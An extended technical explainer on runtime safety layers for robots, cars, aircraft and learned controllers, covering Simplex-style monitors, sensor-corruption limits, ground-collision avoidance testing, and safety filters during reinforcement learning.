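Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, presented a programming language for robots that makes timing part of the safety argument. The programmer supplies a primary controller, a backup controller, a safe set, a smaller "safer" set and the monitor's period Δ. The compiler then generates the monitor. Desai and colleagues call such a module *well-formed* if it meets the following conditions:

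- Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds and control the same outputs.
- The backup controller never lets the system leave the safe set.
- From anywhere in the safe set, the backup controller eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ seconds.
- From the safer set, no controller can take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds.

A well-formed module provably stays safe whatever the primary controller does. The third condition isn't needed for safety, but it ensures that the primary controller gets control back. Programmers must establish the last three conditions with other tools, such as reachability analysis.

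The monitor switches to the backup controller if any sequence of actions could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ seconds. It checks two periods ahead because the next check may be a full period away, and the backup controller may then have to wait another period to run. For the car at 4 m/s, the worst case is full acceleration throughout. With Δ = 0.1 s, the car would cover 0.82 m and reach 4.2 m/s, and would then need 8.82 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch at 9.64 m. With Δ = 0.5 s, it has to switch at 17 m.

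Desai and colleagues tested the language on a surveillance drone. With the primary controller alone, the drone took 10 s to complete one course but sometimes collided. It took 24 s with the backup controller alone and 14 s with both controllers and the monitor.

They also simulated 104 hours of flight. The primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and backup controllers averted 109 potential failures. But the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer didn't run the backup controller in time. The proof doesn't cover these crashes because its first condition was false. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they had not yet tested this.

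Storing a safe command sequence, as Black-Box Simplex does, also protects against a backup controller that responds late, but the monitor itself must still run on time. If the monitor stops sending commands, a separate hardware timer can apply a car's brakes, but an aircraft needs a second computer that can fly it.

### Separating the monitor from the primary controller

Neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, which have unpredictable delays and many openings for attackers. Putting the monitor on a separate computer would protect it, but a small robot may lack the space or power for two computers. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) instead divided a single chip with a *hypervisor*, a program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system its own processors, memory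 and devices.

In their design, the "rich" domain runs the neural network, while the "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup controller. Only the safe domain can command the motors. The two domains exchange data only through channels that the hypervisor, CLARE, controls. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company behind CLARE.

In their first experiment, Nesti and colleagues balanced a pole on a motor-driven arm. The monitor ran every 2 ms and computed an "instability index". The backup controller could recover from any state with an index below 1, and from many others. It took over when the index reached 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. It also took over if the network hadn't delivered a new command in time. They timed each step 10,000 times.

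| Step | Longest measured time |
|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 2.4 µs |
| Reading the network's command | 3.2 µs |
| Computing the instability index | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 3.1 µs |
| Full round trip through the neural network | 3,976 µs |

Deciding whether to switch takes only a few microseconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next check and then for the next motor command. Motor commands go out every 4 ms.

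The longest measured round trip through the network came within 24 µs of its 4 ms deadline, and others could take longer. If delays are independent, 10,000 samples without a miss show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cycles are late, which could still mean a late command every 13 seconds. In this design a late command is harmless because the monitor detects it and switches to the backup controller. A proven time limit is more important for the monitor than for the network, because a late monitor would be dangerous.

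The monitor for the pole also left out the theory's prediction of the next state. It tested only the current state, so a single bad command could in principle have pushed the pole beyond recovery, though this never happened in the experiments. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but they omitted it to save computing time and because the calculated region was much smaller than the true one.

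The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed first to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms, the time between two scans of its laser distance sensor. More than 99% of message round trips between the domains took 10 µs or less, so the sensor was what limited the reaction time.

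They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safe domain limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. This shows that the limits hold when the rich domain sends bad commands. It is weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't break through the hypervisor, because the attack used an input the experimenters had built for it. Both domains also share a chip, so a hardware fault could stop them together.

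### Missing readings and shared sensors

A monitor also needs a rule for what to do without usable data. Many programs represent an invalid reading with a special value called "not a number", and testing whether this value is below a limit always gives false. A monitor that brakes only if "distance < 8" is true will therefore let the car continue when its distance sensor fails.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that monitors classify each condition as established, violated or unknown. A condition counts as unknown if its data is missing, outdated, ambiguous or unauthenticated. The paper adds that the backup controller's guarantee must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggered the switch. For example, if fog blinds the distance sensor, the backup controller can brake in a straight line, but it can't use that sensor to find a parking space.

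Wrong readings are harder to detect than missing ones. Suppose the car's only distance sensor reads 2 m too far. The primary controller drives too close to the wall, and the monitor doesn't detect this because it uses the same sensor. If full braking starts when the sensor reads 8 m, the car is really 6 m away and hits the wall at 2 m/s. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a similar reason for checking actions independently of the planner: the planner and its model of the world may share an error.

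The rover's monitor relied on the same laser distances that the neural network used to steer, so a false reading could have misled both. The monitor didn't use the camera because laser distances are more reliable. Nesti and colleagues didn't address sensor faults, but they recommend a separate module to detect them.

### When some measurements are corrupted

Extra sensors help only if the monitor can work out which readings are correct. Suppose the car is moving at 4 m/s and has three distance sensors, at most one of which is wrong. If they read 10, 10 and 6 m, the third must be wrong, and the car still has room to stop. With only two sensors, reading 10 and 6 m, either could be wrong, so the monitor can't tell whether the car still has room to stop, which it does at 10 m but not at 6 m.

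Four sensors are not enough if two may be wrong, because with readings of 10, 10, 6 and 6 m, either pair could be the faulty one. In general, if q sensors may be wrong, the monitor needs more than 2q sensors. With 2q or fewer, the faulty sensors can all report the same false distance, and the monitor may be unable to tell whether they or the correct sensors are wrong.

Al-Eryani proves a general version for systems with linear equations and noise-free measurements. Suppose an attacker controls up to q measurements, and the monitor may intervene only when the system has really left its normal operating region. This monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining measurements still determine the system's state after the removal of any 2q of them. (The "only if" part assumes that the primary controller can drive the system into the states that the attack hides.)

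The sensors can measure different quantities. Successive readings from a distance sensor also give the car's speed, but a speedometer's readings can't give the distance to the wall. Two distance sensors and a speedometer therefore fail the test for q = 1, because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speedometer.

The theorem allows arbitrary errors, so it covers faulty sensors as well as attacked ones. But q has to include all sensors that can fail together. If low sun can dazzle three identical cameras at once, q is 3 rather than 1.

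Al-Eryani also describes two ways for a monitor to tolerate more corrupted measurements. One is to require only the quantities that matter for safety. In a model of six mobile-network cells with eight measurements, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted measurement if it needed every cell's load, two if it needed only one cell's load, and three if it needed only the total load.

The other is to use measurements that the attacker can't influence, such as counters inside the base stations. If these determine the state on their own, the monitor can ignore the others. With three such counters, the monitor could tolerate corruption of all six measurements from users' phones at once. If the attacker could have corrupted any of the nine, the monitor would have tolerated only two corrupt measurements.

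When neither is possible, the monitor can consider every state that could explain the readings and intervene if any of them is too close to the limit. The car with readings of 10 and 6 m would therefore brake. The true state is always one of these states, so the monitor never misses a danger, but anyone who controls one of the two sensors can stop the car at will.

Al-Eryani simulated an attack on several monitors. One that relied on the attacker's preferred explanation never intervened, and the load reached 52.9 times the safe limit. The monitor that accounted for all explanations kept the load at or below 58% of the limit. But when the same monitor used an estimate that was several steps old without projecting it forward to the present, the load reached 18.5 times the limit.

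Even correct readings from noisy sensors disagree. Suppose two of the car's three distance sensors are accurate to within 0.1 m, and the third may be wrong by any amount. At a true distance of 10 m, the two good sensors might both read 9.9 m and the faulty one 9.7 m. A distance of 9.8 m is within 0.1 m of both the faulty reading and a good one, so the car may appear 0.2 m closer than it is.

In Al-Eryani's general formula, the possible states can differ by up to 2n/γ, where n is the largest noise and γ measures how strongly the remaining sensors respond to a change in the safety-relevant quantity. In the car example, n = 0.1 m and γ = 1, so the states can differ by up to 0.2 m. To avoid needless interventions, the monitor needs a buffer at least 2n/γ wide between the states where it must leave the primary controller alone and those where it intervenes. In the network model, γ was 0.913 and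 the buffer was 0.1, so the monitor could tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. With more noise, the monitor is still safe but may intervene needlessly.

### When monitors disagree

A machine may have several monitors, each for a different danger. Desai and colleagues prove that their modules keep their guarantees when they run together, provided that no two control the same output and each module's proof holds whatever the others do. Their drone had one module for planning routes, one for following them and one for the battery. When the battery ran low, the battery module sent a route to a landing place, and the drone still used the module that avoids collisions to follow it. Desai and colleagues left open what to do when a switch in one module requires another to switch too.

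Their theorem doesn't apply when two monitors control the same brakes. Suppose a van follows the car so closely that it will hit the car if the car brakes harder than 0.5 m/s². At 4 m/s, the monitor for the wall commands full braking only once the car is 8 m from the wall, but the monitor for the van doesn't allow braking that hard.

The simplest solution is to rank the monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design called EVAA, which ranks avoiding the ground above staying inside a permitted area. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) proposes ranking for programs that manage mobile networks. The assurance layer modifies, delays or rejects the lower-ranked action, and it rejects the action if it can't find a better solution in time. The layer should also identify irreversible actions and have a plan to compensate for them. In the car example, ranking the wall first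 keeps the car from hitting the wall but lets the van hit the car.

A single monitor that checks each plan against both dangers can avoid both collisions. It starts braking the car at half strength 16 m from the wall, earlier than either separate monitor would have. Last safe moments calculated separately can therefore be too late when the dangers are combined. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of Auto ICAS, a system for fighter aircraft that chooses one manoeuvre to avoid both the ground and other aircraft.

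*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) combines limits on g-force, altitude and permitted airspace into one safety function with one backup manoeuvre. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set, the system mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command. The system kept a modified F-16 within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. Because the backup manoeuvre has to respect every limit at once, each additional limit can shrink the safe set.

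Another option is to give the monitors different thresholds. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses an aircraft with three independent protections: a safety pilot, a monitor for flight limits such as speed and angle of attack, and a layer that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft in its permitted area. The collision layer has to work within the thresholds of the other two so that it can act before the pilot needs to, without triggering the flight-limit monitor.

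### How faults show in the log

Monitors can fail without anyone noticing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists coverage gaps, wrong thresholds and service interruptions among the causes, and recommends that designers specify what happens when a monitor fails. Each cycle's log entry should include the time, sensor readings, proposed action, action sent and remaining safety margin so that faults can be traced.

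| Fault | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|
| Late primary controller | Switches to the backup controller while the safety margin is still large, with no new command from the primary controller |
| Late backup controller | More than one period between the decision to switch and the first backup command |
| Stalled monitor | Missing cycles |
| Frozen sensor | The same reading again and again while other sensors show movement |
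| Corrupted sensor | Two sensors that differ by more than their combined error limits |
| Wrong model | Errors in predicted motion that keep pointing the same way, such as braking that is always weaker than expected |
| Thresholds too cautious | Frequent interventions with plenty of margin left |
| Conflicting monitors | Incompatible demands in the same cycle, or rapid alternation between two manoeuvres |
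| Error shared by all sensors | Nothing unusual before the accident, so engineers need an independent measurement to find it |

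## Testing for protection and false alarms: ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

A safety layer can run correct code on time and still fail in service because its backup manoeuvre is too weak or its users tire of it and switch it off. Engineers find such problems by testing the complete system. In 2014, after decades of development, the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls fighter aircraft out of dives. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force still operates it.

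The system is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after passing out, becoming disoriented or focusing on something else. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

### How Auto GCAS decides

The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup is a single recovery manoeuvre that the system simulates repeatedly. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) describes the general cycle, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the F-16's manoeuvre.

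1. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now.
2. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a stored terrain map and adds a safety buffer.
3. If the path stays above the buffer, the pilot keeps control.
4. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back. The pilot can also override the system.

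The full terrain data would use too much memory, so NASA developed a compressed map. The compression raises each tile above all the original heights within it. Compression errors can therefore make the system act slightly early but never late.

### A rescue in May 2016

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates to 5 May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him to recover three times, when the F-16 was at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic cockpit voice warning of "altitude, altitude" sounded just above 11,000 feet.

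Auto GCAS took over at about 8,700 feet and 650 knots, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). It rolled the aircraft upright and pulled up, and the recovery ended less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the pilot recalls thinking he was waking up in bed. He needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the aircraft under control. At the speed of that dive, only two to three seconds passed between the first automatic warning and the takeover, so a better warning would not have helped him.

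### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers gave the system three requirements, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki use the same three in a plan they wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying the technology in light aircraft (*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, 2024).

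The first requirement means that the system must not cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* gives the example of a system that can't confirm which way up the aircraft is. It switches itself off, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. This reverses the usual advice that a monitor should switch to the backup when data is missing. Braking a car is usually safe even if a sensor has failed, but rolling an aircraft "upright" is dangerous if its orientation is unknown. Switching off also leaves control with the pilot, who is nearly always able to fly the aircraft. LeClair and colleagues cite accidents caused by safety systems on the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence that designers must do more than show that a system prevents crashes.

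Not interfering with the pilot ranks above preventing collisions, because a system that pilots ignore or switch off cannot prevent them. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues identified excessive false warnings as the main weakness of the systems of that time in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998), because pilots soon learned to ignore them. Hook and colleagues add that some pilots disabled such systems entirely. An automatic system has to meet a higher standard than a warning system because an unneeded activation maneuvers the aircraft.

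Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, said that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, he recalls that they came to accept it because they reasoned that a pilot with only a split second left to react has obviously misunderstood the situation and should no longer be in control. This argument holds only if the system never acts earlier than that.

### The 1.5-second criterion

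Engineers need a numerical limit to test whether a system interferes with pilots. For Auto GCAS, the limit is 1.5 seconds of time available, which is the time left before a recovery would come too late. According to Aviation Today (2018), pilots who are conscious and know where they are will have reacted by that point, so a system that waits until after it won't get in their way. Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the system for the F-16 and F-35, told the magazine that the figure came from extensive testing.

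The figure agrees with US Air Force flight-test practice as LeClair and colleagues describe it. Testers treat a planned dive as low risk if the crew would have more than 8 seconds to notice an error. They treat it as medium risk below 4 seconds and high risk below 2.5 seconds. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a well-tested automatic recovery system.

The criterion gives designers a window for the layer to intervene. Suppose a driver approaching the wall at 4 m/s always brakes with at least 1.5 seconds to spare. Full braking still works as late as 8 m from the wall, so this driver brakes at 14 m or earlier. A layer that intervenes between 14 m and 8 m prevents the crash without disturbing the driver. The earlier allowance for weak brakes and a delay takes up 1.29 m of those 6 m. If errors took up more than 6 m, the designer would have to accept either unnecessary interventions or crashes.

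A limit in seconds adapts to speed, unlike a fixed height. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. A light aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute loses 25 feet in the same time.

Light aircraft may need a different limit. From a small number of test flights, LeClair and colleagues judge that activation with 4 to 10 seconds available is acceptable for a civilian pilot who is disoriented and unaware of the danger. Light aircraft autopilots usually pull less than 2 g, so they need to start a recovery earlier than a fighter does.

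Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) write in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that researchers have paid less attention to unneeded activations than to preventing crashes. Their design uses control barrier functions, which tend to intervene early, and adapts them to flight conditions to avoid such activations.

### The service record

Published counts of rescues differ, partly because they come from different times. In the latest count tied to a date, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

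These counts show that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many dives it failed to stop and how many of the rescued pilots would have recovered on their own. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. Hook and colleagues, citing a 2021 source, write that no aircraft with the system had crashed this way.

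Aircraft with the system can still crash. It detects only the ground, so it cannot prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Auto ICAS, the combined system, covers both dangers, but the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for exchanging their positions. LeClair and colleagues also mention crashes with the landing gear down, when an interlock can prevent the system from acting. Without the interlock, the system might treat every landing as a collision.

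### Testing protection in a light aircraft

General aviation, which consists mostly of small private aircraft, accounted for 62% of civil flying hours between 2000 and 2019 but over 95% of deaths. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground-collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2% of fatal general aviation accidents. They tested a NASA-developed version for the FAA, using a model of a Cessna 172.

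A light aircraft can't pull up as hard as a fighter, but it flies slowly enough to turn away from rising ground. NASA's version therefore simulates three recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It takes over only when the last recovery that is still safe is about to become unsafe.

To test protection, Hook and colleagues had an autopilot fly the simulated aircraft towards the ground. The flights took place over 2,500 square miles of southern California, mostly flat in the north and mountainous in the south. Each run began with a random position, speed, bank angle, rate of descent and wind. They excluded starts in which the collision-avoidance system was already commanding a recovery, since it would have had no chance to act in time. After each run, they compared the flight path with an independent set of terrain heights.

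They simulated 64,493 flights. The system activated in 49,804 of them, and 771 of those ended in a crash.

| Recovery | Activations | Ended without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.61% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.65% |
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.78% |
| All | 49,804 | 98.45% |

Many of the crashes happened close to stalling speed in steep mountains, where the aircraft could not climb much. Hook and colleagues attribute the weaker result for left turns to inaccurate path prediction. The system also chose right turns almost six times as often as left turns, though over varied terrain it should choose each about equally often. This suggests a bias in the prediction or in how the program breaks ties.

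They had already tested the path prediction separately in 645 trials. With winds above 10 knots, the aircraft strayed from the predicted path in turns by up to 200 feet more than the permitted error. In the large simulation, however, wind speed had almost no correlation with how close the aircraft came to the ground. Most of the simulated winds were light, so an average over all flights could easily hide a problem in strong winds. Testing each component separately is therefore worthwhile even when the complete system does well.

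The 98.45% figure is precise for this set of simulated flights, but it doesn't predict the share of real accidents the system would prevent, because real emergencies have a different mix of speeds, terrain and pilot errors. A test with more mountains would probably give a lower figure for the same software.

### Replaying real flights to find nuisance activations

Artificial dives can't show how often the system would bother a pilot in normal flying, so Hook and colleagues used position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles from January to April 2021. They estimated missing quantities, such as bank angle, from the recorded motion, then fed the data to the system to see when it would have taken over.

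The data covered 8,241 flight segments and 3,377 hours. The system would have activated at least once in 34.05% of the segments, and 6,757 times in total, or about twice an hour. Most of these activations would have occurred near runways, often when student pilots were practising landings and taking off again without stopping.

The system already ignored the ground inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March data, this feature cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, but many of the rest happened just outside the rectangles. Hook and colleagues suggest preventing activations within a set distance of a runway instead. That would reduce nuisance activations further but also remove protection from aircraft in real danger near an airport.

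Some activations in the replay happened during practice emergency landings away from a runway, and Hook and colleagues judged several of these to be warranted rather than nuisances. Others came from errors in the recordings, including sudden false drops in altitude. The hourly rate is also only approximate because the recorded flight path was fixed. In real flight, the first recovery would have changed the aircraft's path and perhaps prevented later activations.

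The system was designed to keep the predicted path 50 feet above the ground, but most recoveries in the simulated dives cleared the ground by more than that. Earlier tests had found that the predicted paths were lower than the aircraft's actual ones, so the system may have been acting too soon. If so, correcting the prediction would be better than shrinking the 50-foot buffer, which also has to cover other errors.

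### A test procedure for any safety layer

The same approach works for cars, robots and other machines.

1. Generate many dangerous situations, including ones near the limits of what the backup controller can handle.
2. Run each situation twice from the same starting state, once with the layer and once without it. The second run shows whether an intervention was needed.
3. Run or replay a large sample of ordinary operation, in which the primary controller did nothing wrong.
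4. Test the prediction, the sensors and the backup controller separately, especially in rare conditions.
5. Change the buffer and repeat the tests to find out how much protection each reduction in nuisance activations costs.

The results should include at least these measures:

- *Missed detections* are crashes in which the layer never intervened, as a share of the situations that end in a crash without it. Crashes after an intervention need a separate count, because they indicate a weak backup or a late start. In the Cessna simulations there was one missed detection, which Hook and colleagues excluded because the aircraft had started too close to the ground.
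- *Nuisance activations* are unneeded interventions per hour of ordinary operation. Two an hour is informative only together with the fact that most happened near runways.
- *Time in control* is the share of operating time during which the backup controller is in charge. A few long interventions may disrupt a task more than many short ones. On the F-16, Auto GCAS usually needs control for a second or less, according to Plane & Pilot.
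- *Size of the change* is the difference between the proposed action and the one sent. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring it at each moment or adding it up over time.
- *Margin at intervention* is the time or distance left before the last safe moment. If it is usually large, the layer is acting too early.

No single measure is enough, because a layer can score perfectly on some of them by always intervening or never intervening. Testers also need to record the largest change a layer makes to the car's acceleration, as well as the total, because gentle and hard braking can give the same total. Suppose the primary controller tries to keep the car moving at 4 m/s towards the wall. For any layer that slows the car to a stop without speeding it up again, the change in acceleration integrated over time is 4 m/s, however hard it brakes.

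### What tests can show about rare failures

LeClair and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure and propose a limit for each, adapted partly from the rules for systems that prevent mid-air collisions.

| Failure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation: the system works as designed but acts when it isn't needed | 1 in 1,000 flight hours when cruising over mountains; 1 in 10 when flying continuously at low level there |
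| Erroneous activation: a fault, such as a wrong terrain map, creates a risk of collision | 1 in 10,000 hours near airports; 1 in 100,000 en route |
| Unresolved collision: the system tries to avoid the ground but fails | 1 in 1,000 hours |

In the Cessna simulations, 1.55% of activations ended in a crash. Because an aircraft rarely needs rescuing, the crash rate per flight hour is far below the third limit. But LeClair and colleagues also discuss a limit of 1 in 1,000 per rescue attempt, and 1.55% is about fifteen times that limit.

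They judge the overall effect by a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (risk of collision with the system) / (risk of collision without it).

The numerator includes collisions that the system can't prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. A ratio below 1 means the system makes flying safer overall.

The proposed limit on erroneous activations may be too loose to guarantee that the system prevents more fatal accidents than it causes. LeClair and colleagues give 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for general aviation, or 9.8 per million. If the system could prevent 26.2% of them, it would prevent about 2.6 per million hours. At the en-route limit, it would also cause ten dangerous activations per million hours. If more than about a quarter of those ended in a fatal crash, the system would cause more fatal accidents than it prevented. Pilots would probably recover from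 most of them in clear daylight, but LeClair and colleagues warn that recovery is harder in cloud, where the pilot must check other instruments to tell whether the activation is a mistake.

Flight tests alone can't show that failures are this rare. LeClair and colleagues based their plan on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, which included recreations of real accidents. They describe nuisance activations as infrequent, but even 61.3 hours with none would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation, and confirming one below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous flying.

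Simulation can cover many more situations than flight tests, which is why LeClair and colleagues consider it necessary. But it can't reveal an error that the simulator shares with the system, such as an overestimate of how well the aircraft climbs, so flight tests are still needed to check the simulator. Measuring ordinary climbs and turns is enough to reveal a wrong model, so these tests can be useful without including a rare failure.

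Service records can cover far more flight hours than a test programme. They are most useful if operators record every activation, including unneeded ones, because rescues alone are not enough to estimate how often the system fails.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for aircraft that contain functions too complex to verify by ordinary means. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft. The 2021 edition, which LeClair and colleagues use, covers aircraft systems in general and has "run-time assurance" in its title.

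As Hook and colleagues describe it, the standard's architecture has the same four parts as the basic design introduced earlier. The standard calls the primary controller the *complex function* and the backup controller the *recovery function*. The monitor must detect imminent danger, and the switch must then transfer control to the recovery function. The recovery function, usually an autopilot with predetermined operating limits, must return the aircraft to a safe state.

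A design with these four parts still needs evidence that each one is reliable enough. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose developing the collision-avoidance software to level C, the third-strictest of the five levels for aviation software, and keeping it independent of the autopilot. The software would request a manoeuvre, and the autopilot would carry it out only at its normal rates, so a software fault couldn't suddenly push the controls to their limits. The pilot would receive visual and spoken alerts and could disconnect the system at any time.

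Some existing operating limits would also have to change. The manual for one autopilot used in the Piper Cherokee requires pilots to switch it off below 200 feet on approach and below 800 feet at other times. A ground-collision avoidance system has to work at those heights, so LeClair and colleagues recommend an exception for emergency use, based on tests of how the system performs there.

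## Applying the method to learned controllers and general AI systems

A safety layer changes what a machine does. If the primary controller learns while the layer is running, the layer also changes what the controller learns.

A reinforcement-learning program adjusts its *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. A car that learned to drive near a wall this way would hit the wall many times. With a safety layer, it could practise without crashing, because the induction described earlier holds for random actions as well as skilled ones.

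Engineers can also train the policy in a simulator without the layer and add the layer only at deployment. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained without the layer may never learn to act safely, while one trained with it may come to rely on it. A third option is to train with the layer and penalise the policy for proposing actions that the layer has to correct.

### Neural Simplex: learning from actions that never happened

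Suppose the car is 8.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. The policy proposes full acceleration, and the layer brakes instead. If the training program records that the car accelerated and then slowed down safely, the policy learns that accelerating towards walls is harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises recording the action the machine carried out, in this case braking. That record is correct, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had accelerated.

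Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently after a switch, and nothing corrects the primary controller. They proposed an early solution in which the primary controller is a neural network that a program retrains after each override.

1. The network proposes an action that would make recovery impossible, so the backup controller takes over.
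2. The network goes on proposing actions, but they no longer reach the machine. At each step, the program simulates what the proposed action would have done.
3. If the action would have made recovery impossible, the program records it with a large negative reward. Otherwise the reward depends on performance.
4. The program retrains the network on these records, mixed with data from its original training.
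5. The network regains control when a simulation predicts no further override for a set number of steps, or when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

The network can receive a penalty for proposing to accelerate towards the wall without the car doing so. The program can also add random noise to the simulated actions, which gives the network more varied experience at no risk.

To test whether penalising unrecoverable proposals helps, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum. Some networks learned from the backup controller's corrections. Others received a penalty for each unrecoverable proposal, and the backup's actions served only to end the run safely. After a million training steps, each network was tested from the same 1,000 random starting states. With both learning algorithms they tried, the networks trained on corrections proposed an unrecoverable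 action in every run, while the penalised networks never did. The contrast may be less extreme in systems more complex than a pendulum.

### Effects on exploration and reward

In most later experiments, a safety layer helped training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that filtering eliminated safety violations during training, reduced the experience needed, and improved the final performance of the policy and filter together. The policy was trained on the same filtered system that it would later control.

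*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a policy to plan paths for a drifting vehicle. With the filter, training converged faster and the average reward was higher. At first, the filter changed the policy's commands heavily, but the vehicle still strayed so far from its path that runs ended early. Later, the policy needed fewer corrections and the runs lasted longer.

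A high reward does not show that a policy is safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. With one, it earned a high reward early and had only a few accidents.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that improves its own model during training as data comes in. In some tasks, the reward fell after the shield was updated and recovered once the policy had adapted to it.

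*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that strict safety limits during training need not lower the best performance a policy can reach, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. With a suitable filter and unlimited training, a policy trained without any knowledge of the safety rules can perform as well as one trained with them in mind. The theorem doesn't bound how much training this takes, and its guarantee doesn't hold if the filter blocks safe actions that the best policy would need.

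### A driving shield that was too cautious

Cano Córdoba's driving simulations used shields of that kind. Two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car accelerated or braked. To be safe, the shield's model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, which was set at 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the highest speed in the model, a car braking at that rate needs 100 m to stop, while a real car on a dry road can brake about four times as hard and stop in about 25 m.

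The shield's information about the other car could also be up to 1.5 seconds old. Older information made the shield intervene earlier and stay active longer. The shield guarded against the worst the other driver could do, even when that didn't happen, and often switched on and off several times in one approach.

The shield prevented every collision. But Cano Córdoba concludes that such caution can limit performance too much and reduce users' trust, and questions whether worst-case shields are viable. The thesis gives no performance score for the driving tests. In a simpler game, where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child, the average score fell from 50.1 with up-to-date observations to 30.2 with observations three steps old.

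More training can't remove a performance loss of this kind, because the policy can only optimize within the actions the shield allows. The remedy is a more accurate model, fresher data or a rule that tolerates some risk. Cano Córdoba used a probabilistic shield for a car park, which intervenes only when a collision is likely enough.

### Policies that rely on correction

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect of removing the filter after training. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles. They trained four policies: one with the filter, one with a penalty, one with both, and one with neither. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts.

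| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

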